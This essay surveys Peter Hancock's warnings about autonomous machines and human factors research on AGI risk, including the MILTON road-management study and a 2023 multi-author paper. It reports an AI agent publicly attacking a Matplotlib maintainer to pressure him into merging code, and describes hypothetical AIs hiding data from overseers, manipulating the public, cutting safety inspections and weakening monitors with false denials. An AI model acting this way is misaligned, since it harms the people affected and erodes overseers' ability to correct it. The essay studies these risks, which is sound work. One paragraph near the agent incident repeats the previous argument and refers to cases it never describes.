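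For example, a traveller might let an AI assistant book their trips. At first they gain free time and can still overrule it. After a few years they no longer know which airlines fly where, and they choose among the three options the assistant shows them. If airlines then close their own booking pages because nearly all customers use assistants, the traveller cannot go back to booking directly. They still make as many choices as before, but the assistant makes most of the important decisions before showing them the list.

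People have always delegated tasks. Someone who hires an accountant gives up control over their tax return but is freer as a result, provided they can dismiss the accountant and either do the work themselves or find another. Hancock's paradox is therefore most convincing where people lose the skill or the opportunity to take a task back, as he fears will happen with driving.

Hancock calls the risk existential, but specifies that it threatens at least the independence of individual human beings. Losing independence is a different danger from extinction (the travellers in the example all survive), and a much easier one to believe in.

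### Does the warning need self-awareness?

In his 2016 statement, Hancock assumes only that machines learn, change and become harder to predict. He does not mention self-awareness there or in his 2023 answer. Harper's best objection therefore applies to one version of the warning but not to another.

The simpler version does not require a will to power either. Suppose a manager tells an agent to reduce delays at a warehouse. The agent finds that safety inspections hold up the lorries, so it schedules fewer of them. The manager wanted the inspections but never said so, because a human employee would not have needed to be told. The agent followed the manager's instruction but acted against the manager's wishes. It did not need self-awareness or any goal beyond shorter delays to do this.

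*It's risk, Jim, but not as we know it* (2022), a study by researchers in Salmon's group, found the same pattern in an imagined uncrewed combat aircraft system run by an AGI. The most critical risks it identified arose when the AGI pursued its goals at the expense of the system's other values, or became too intelligent for people to manage, rather than when it performed poorly. Because the system does not exist, the study does not show how likely either outcome is, but tests that look only for poor performance would miss both.

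Behaviour that looks like a will to power can also arise from an ordinary goal. Nearly any task is easier with more money, more access and fewer interruptions, so an agent that is good at finding ways to finish a task may pursue them. The warehouse agent might seek control of the inspectors' calendar for this reason alone.

Self-awareness would matter more to a threat to humanity than to a missed inspection. A machine with lasting aims of its own might resist correction for years and across many tasks, whereas the warehouse agent stops causing trouble once somebody notices the problem and changes the instruction. Even then, awareness may not be essential, since an agent could pursue a badly chosen goal for a long time without it. But to threaten humanity, an agent would need much greater reach and much better ways of avoiding correction than the warehouse agent has.

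### An agent that attacked its reviewer

One real incident fits the simpler version. Undark's *Autonomous AI Agents Have an Ethics Problem* (2026) describes how Scott Shambaugh, a volunteer who helps maintain the code library Matplotlib, rejected a contribution from an AI agent. The agent then researched him and attacked him on its blog, presenting a routine technical decision as prejudice and trying to shame him into accepting the code. The person responsible for the agent later contacted him anonymously.

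Harper had imagined a disobedient machine as one that refuses to do its job, whereas this agent refused to stop doing its job. The case also supports the idea in Kaptelinin's title, because a person had set the agent up and given it somewhere to publish. A single incident cannot show how common such behaviour is, or how much that person's instructions encouraged it.

Hancock predicted in 2023 that machines would try to manipulate their constraints, and the agent did something similar. A maintainer's review limits what goes into the library, and the agent put pressure on Shambaugh, who had applied that limit, by attacking him publicly. It is less clear whether the case also supports Hancock's explanation, because an agent that seeks power and an agent that is only removing an obstacle to its task may act the same way at first. Their later behavior should differ, since the agent removing an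 obstacle has no reason to continue once its task is finished.

These cases closely match Hancock's 2023 prediction that machines would try to manipulate their constraints, since the agents weakened the system that monitored them. It is less clear whether the cases also support his explanation. An agent that removes an obstacle to its task may do exactly the same thing as an agent that seeks power. They should behave differently once the task is finished, because the first then has no reason to keep its new freedom. But even if the motive is benign, the people in charge of monitoring are left with a system that doesn't work, and an agent's false denial makes the failure harder to discover.

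Hancock wrote in 2016 that people would not put constraints on these machines. Developers do train chatbots to refuse some requests, which is a constraint, so his unqualified prediction was wrong. His doubts about society are harder to dismiss. A company that sets a limit on its own product can later loosen it, and competitors don't have to adopt it. Any limits the agent's makers had set also failed to prevent its attack on Shambaugh.

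## Can human factors make artificial general intelligence safer?

Hancock doubts that people will put limits on autonomous machines, but he has helped work out what those limits could be. In 2019 he, Paul Salmon and Tony Carden wrote *To protect us from the risks of advanced artificial intelligence* for The Conversation, a website where academics write for the public. They imagine AGIs that reach their goals in ways nobody wanted. One, assigned to prevent HIV, kills everyone who carries the virus. Another flies a military drone and wipes out a whole community because it has decided that only this will guarantee destroying its target.

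A machine capable of this would presumably know that people would object, but its goal might give it no reason to care. Salmon, Hancock and Carden point out that many controls on people depend on consciousness, emotions and moral values. An AGI might therefore need rules that a doctor doesn't, such as one against ending a disease by killing the patients.

### Three kinds of control

The article calls for controls on the people who develop AGI, inside the AGI, and in the wider system around it. Suppose a city wants an AGI to run its water supply. A law could make the developer test it on simulated droughts before selling it. A rule inside the AGI could forbid it from cutting off hospitals. The city could keep some valves that only a person can turn.

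The valves matter most if the AGI finds a way around its own rules, as Hancock expects. Even then, they protect the city only if the AGI cannot persuade the person in charge to turn them. UniSC's *Managing the risks posed by Artificial General Intelligence* describes a three-year project at the University of the Sunshine Coast, where Salmon works, to design and test all three kinds of control.

Salmon, Carden and Hancock (2021), in *Putting the humanity into inhuman systems*, asked which human factors methods could help make artificial general intelligence safer. As their example, they used Prometheus, a fictional AI from the physicist Max Tegmark's book *Life 3.0*. According to SuperSummary's guide to the book, a group called the Omega Team uses Prometheus to build an entertainment empire, become immensely rich and reshape world politics by subtly manipulating people through the news.

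The 2021 paper considers fifteen categories of HFE method. The field's methods include ways to lay out a control room, measure mental workload and predict how a whole organisation might fail. Salmon and colleagues conclude that every category could contribute to the design of an AGI, although some methods would need further development.

That is encouraging for the field, but a developer with limited time still wouldn't know where to start. Prometheus is also an awkward example for HFE, because the Omega Team gets what it wants from the machine. Much of HFE improves the fit between machines and their users, and a better fit would only have made the Omega Team more powerful. Controls on developers and the wider system are more relevant to that danger.

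### An AGI that runs the roads

McLean, King and colleagues (2023) applied one of these methods in *Forecasting emergent risks in advanced AI systems*, a later study from Salmon's group. Salmon and Carden took part in the study, but Hancock did not. The researchers imagined a government-owned AGI called MILTON that manages the roads of one Australian state in about 2050. They gave it the goals of making the roads safe, efficient, environmentally sustainable and affordable. MILTON controls driverless cars, road signs and surveillance systems, while a human team monitors it.

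The researchers first mapped how this system would work. They identified five main tasks, such as monitoring the roads and managing public relations, and 33 agents, including police, cyclists, governments and phone apps. They also listed 41 kinds of information the tasks and agents would need, and drew links to show what depends on what. They found 15 of the 20 possible one-way links between the five tasks, a density of 0.75. When the density is this high, a failure in one task can easily spread to the others.

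They then broke each link in turn, supposing that a piece of information had failed to get through, and asked what could go wrong. For example, if MILTON does not send crash data to car makers, they cannot use it to design safer cars. They identified 363 risks this way. The table shows the main types, and a single risk can count in more than one row.

| Type of risk | Broken links between tasks | Broken links between agents |
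|---|---|---|
| All risks | 141 | 222 |
| Safety | 65 | 118 |
| Efficiency | 51 | 81 |
| Public relations | 38 | 35 |
| Environment | 7 | 14 |
| MILTON leaves human control | 11 | 10 |
| Cost | 6 | 12 |

About half the risks concern safety, and only 21 concern MILTON leaving human control. In most of the examples McLean and colleagues give of lost control, MILTON's controllers stop receiving information about its plans, reasoning or behaviour, so they cannot tell when to step in, even though MILTON has not escaped. This is the problem of the bored driver on a much larger scale, except that MILTON might also withhold information on purpose. The researchers suggest that it could hide rising crash figures to avoid losing some of its powers.

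They also found that MILTON would have to reach pedestrians and cyclists mainly through apps and the media. It could use the same channels to campaign against human drivers, or persuade insurers to raise those drivers' premiums. Hancock's fear that ordinary driving will end could then come true without a law banning it.

The study treats poor public relations as a risk partly because an unhappy public might get rid of MILTON. But the public's power to do so is also a safeguard, and an AGI that was very good at public relations would weaken that safeguard.

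The number 363 depends on how finely the researchers divided the information, and it counts a missing maintenance report the same as a loss of control, so it shouldn't be taken as a measure of danger. One researcher broke the links and the others reviewed the results, but nobody outside the team checked them. The method looks for missing information, so it can overlook false information. The researchers also left out the risks of connecting MILTON to the internet. The study is more useful as a checklist that designers can use, before anyone builds such a system, to see which information must reach people.

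### Ten researchers, three questions

Salmon, Hancock and eight other HFE researchers gave their views of AGI in *Managing the risks of Artificial General Intelligence* (2023). Each independently wrote roughly 500 words on what the main risks are, which HFE concepts matter most, and how HFE can help. Salmon compiled the answers and allowed only minor corrections, so the published paper keeps the researchers' disagreements.

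Salmon wants HFE specialists to immediately join the teams that develop AGI and stay involved from the first design to daily operation. He fears that a well-intentioned AGI could be catastrophic by doing what its designers built it to do. He also thinks that people who work on AI safety do not fully understand what HFE can offer, and that his colleagues will not solve this by talking only to each other.

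Chris Baber argues that alignment, the attempt to make an AI's goals match human values, cannot solve the problem. Engineers often express values as utilities, numbers that rate how good each outcome is, but Baber doubts that human values are clear and consistent enough for this. If people add a new number to block one kind of bad behaviour, the AGI may find another, leading to an arms race. Baber would rather have machines learn from the consequences of actions in particular cases, with room for stories and negotiation.

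This is a good argument against writing down a complete formula for human values. It is a weaker argument against alignment in general, because developers also train language models with written principles and people's judgements of particular answers. This training is closer to what Baber recommends, although it still turns many of those judgements into numbers.

Nancy Cooke rejects the premise that AGI is possible. She thinks people and AI are intelligent in different ways, and that AI can't replicate a human being, just as a human being can't replicate a dog's sense of smell. She prefers narrow AI that does one thing very well, much as handlers train a dog to find either drugs or bombs.

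Mary Cummings worries more about people who think that AGI already exists, and sees overtrust in current AI as the urgent danger. She mentions Tesla drivers who climb into the back seat because the car seems able to drive itself, and she expects someone to die after trusting ChatGPT's medical advice because it once recommended a good lotion for itching.

The paper nevertheless reports a "clear consensus" that AGI could pose a significant threat to human health and wellbeing. This is true in a weak sense, since even Cooke says that the risks of AGI, if it ever arrived, would resemble those of earlier technologies such as guns, which threaten human health. But there was no consensus on an existential threat, which the paper's summary lists for only six of the ten. Catherine Burns writes that the risk is "us", since AGI would learn from people and could pick up either their hatred or their kindness.

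All ten were also HFE researchers who already worked on AI, so their agreement that the field can contribute is less surprising than their disagreement about the danger.

### How have their forecasts held up?

The group's expectations about timing varied widely. The 2019 article gave a range from 2029 to the end of the century, while UniSC described a consensus that AGI would arrive by 2050. In the 2023 paper, Scott McLean thought chatbots had made AGI look possible but still a long way off. Neville Stanton cited predictions ranging from 50 years to never. Carden expected a gradual change as AI systems learned to handle more kinds of problems.

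Carden's answer has held up best. As of late 2026, a single general-purpose model can write large programs, prove theorems that mathematicians had failed to prove for decades and work through long tasks as an agent. People can reasonably disagree about whether this is AGI, since it still cannot do many kinds of physical work. But anyone who waits for AGI to arrive on a recognisable date before acting will probably start too late.

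Cooke's argument looks much weaker now. She may still be right that AI will never replicate a human mind, but a machine does not have to think like a person to solve the same problems. Her preference for narrow AI does not depend on this argument, because general systems can be possible and still be a bad idea.

Cummings called ChatGPT "unquestionably" narrow, but that description no longer fits the leading models. Her warning about overtrust has held up better, because people have more reason to stop checking a more capable model.

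### Why Hancock expects HFE to have little effect

In the 2023 paper, Hancock is gloomiest about his own profession. He writes that companies adopt human-centred design when it helps them make money and drop it when they even suspect it threatens their returns. HFE can also influence products through professional standards, but he thinks these take too long to keep up with AGI. He expects his field to be a "laudable, logical, but little-felt influence".

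The paper's summary table makes Hancock appear to recommend two measures that he mainly doubted. Under useful concepts and methods, it lists him for human-centred design, although his answer explains why such design will have little effect. Under required actions, it lists him for imposing limits on AGI. He does call this the challenge, but he adds that AGI will work to remove the limits and will most likely win.

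His professional society makes a more hopeful argument about profit. In a submission to the US government, HFES (2025) cites a McKinsey study in which companies with strong user-centred design outperformed their competitors by as much as two to one. This does not prove that the design caused the success, because successful companies may have more money to spend on design. Even if it did, Hancock could accept the finding, because he says that companies use human-centred design when it pays. The hard cases are those in which safer design is less profitable, as it might be for a chatbot that encourages people to check its answers. Such a chatbot may be safer than one that sounds certain, but customers may prefer the one that sounds certain.

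McLean is much more optimistic about HFE than Hancock, but supports his complaint about speed. McLean warns that most of the field's methods produce a static picture and often take a long time. The MILTON study, for instance, needed three online workshops and a two-day meeting before the researchers could begin breaking links. An AI developer might replace its model before such a study was finished. McLean wants to combine HFE methods with computer simulations, which researchers could rerun many times as a system changes.

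Hancock goes further, saying that AGI may overcome its limits in attoseconds. An attosecond is a billionth of a billionth of a second, in which light travels about the width of a water molecule, so no computer could do anything useful in that time. More broadly, he argues that people cannot correct a machine that acts much faster than they do. This is a serious problem once the machine is running, but less of one beforehand, when developers can take as long as they like to test it. Much of what an AGI might be trying to achieve, such as putting up a building or getting a contract signed, also happens at human speed.

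Whether developers will take that time depends partly on HFE's influence, and on this point Hancock had some support from his co-authors. The joint paper found little evidence in 2023 that HFE was affecting AGI development. Burns worried that the field was already behind and "not part of the conversation". She wanted HFE students to take courses in machine learning, and researchers to publish where computer scientists would read their work.

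### Are humans still necessary?

In *Are Humans Still Necessary?* (2023), an article in the journal *Ergonomics*, Hancock extended these doubts to work in general. He expects that people will eventually lose even the job of supervising machines, and perhaps the jobs of maintaining and designing them. If that happens, human factors researchers will have much less human work to study.

Hancock points to mines without miners and dairy farms without farmers. Automation came early to lifts and airport shuttles because engineers could control the surroundings. Tree trimming is harder to automate, and people still do it partly because nobody has found it worthwhile to build a robot for the job. But he notes that more jobs can be automated as robots improve and employers redesign workplaces to suit them. A warehouse built for robots may have no lights or walkways, so a person could not work there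 even if the company wanted to hire one.

Hancock therefore asks whether researchers should still mainly study individual people. He suggests that combinations of people and technology are becoming the source of motives that may not be human. For example, a company's software may learn to show customers whatever keeps them looking at a screen, even if no employee set out to waste their time.

*Are humans still necessary?*, by See, Gilpin-McMinn and colleagues (2025), took up Hancock's question with a debate, opinion polling, roundtable discussions and queries to AI systems. The debaters argued for and against the need for human workers on human, technological and economic grounds. The researchers, including Cooke, concluded that AI may take over routine tasks but that people will probably remain essential for complex decisions, creativity and ethical questions. They recommend treating work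 as a partnership between people and AI instead of a competition.

Debates and polls are good for finding out what people think, but they cannot show what machines will be able to do. Asking an AI doesn't help much either, because its answer largely reflects what people have written. The claim about creativity looks doubtful now that AI has solved famous problems in mathematics. In 2023, Hancock also objected to the idea of partnership because he thought optimists were describing creative, highly skilled jobs like their own, whereas most people do more routine work.

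The claim about ethics is stronger because people have a right to a say in the systems they depend on, even if they don't always make better ethical decisions. A city might not need any human workers to run its water supply, but the people who drink the water should still have a say in how the AGI runs it. HFE could help them use that right by making sure they can understand what the AGI is doing and stop it.

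### Is the discipline fading?

While See and colleagues were defending the need for people, HFE researchers were also debating whether their own field was needed. Joost de Winter, who had accused Hancock in 2019 of dwelling on the dangers of automation, wrote with Yke Bauke Eisma that HFE was fading. Hancock, Salmon, Baber and Endsley were among the researchers who wrote ten commentaries in response. Many of the commentators disagreed and defended the field's value.

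De Winter and Eisma (2025), in *Ergonomics and human factors*, replied that the field lags behind AI, is stuck in the achievements of the last century and is in decline. They argue that membership numbers, conference attendance and new regulations show activity but not necessarily impact. Regulations deserve more credit than this because, unlike conferences, they can force a company to change its product. *Whither Human Factors in the Era of AI?* (2025), a commentary in the proceedings of the society's annual meeting, also answered two articles in *Ergonomics* that seemed to question whether the discipline was necessary.

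De Winter and Hancock now agree that their field has too little influence, but disagree about why. Hancock blames profit and the speed of technology, which HFE researchers can do little about. De Winter and Eisma blame the field itself and want it to embrace AI, which its members can act on.

They also observe that other disciplines are answering important questions about how people and AI work together, often without HFE researchers. It matters more to the public that someone does this work than which department does it. A computer scientist who measures when people overtrust a chatbot is doing human factors research, even if they don't call it that. But researchers who haven't read Bainbridge may not learn until after an accident that people are bad at monitoring machines that rarely fail.
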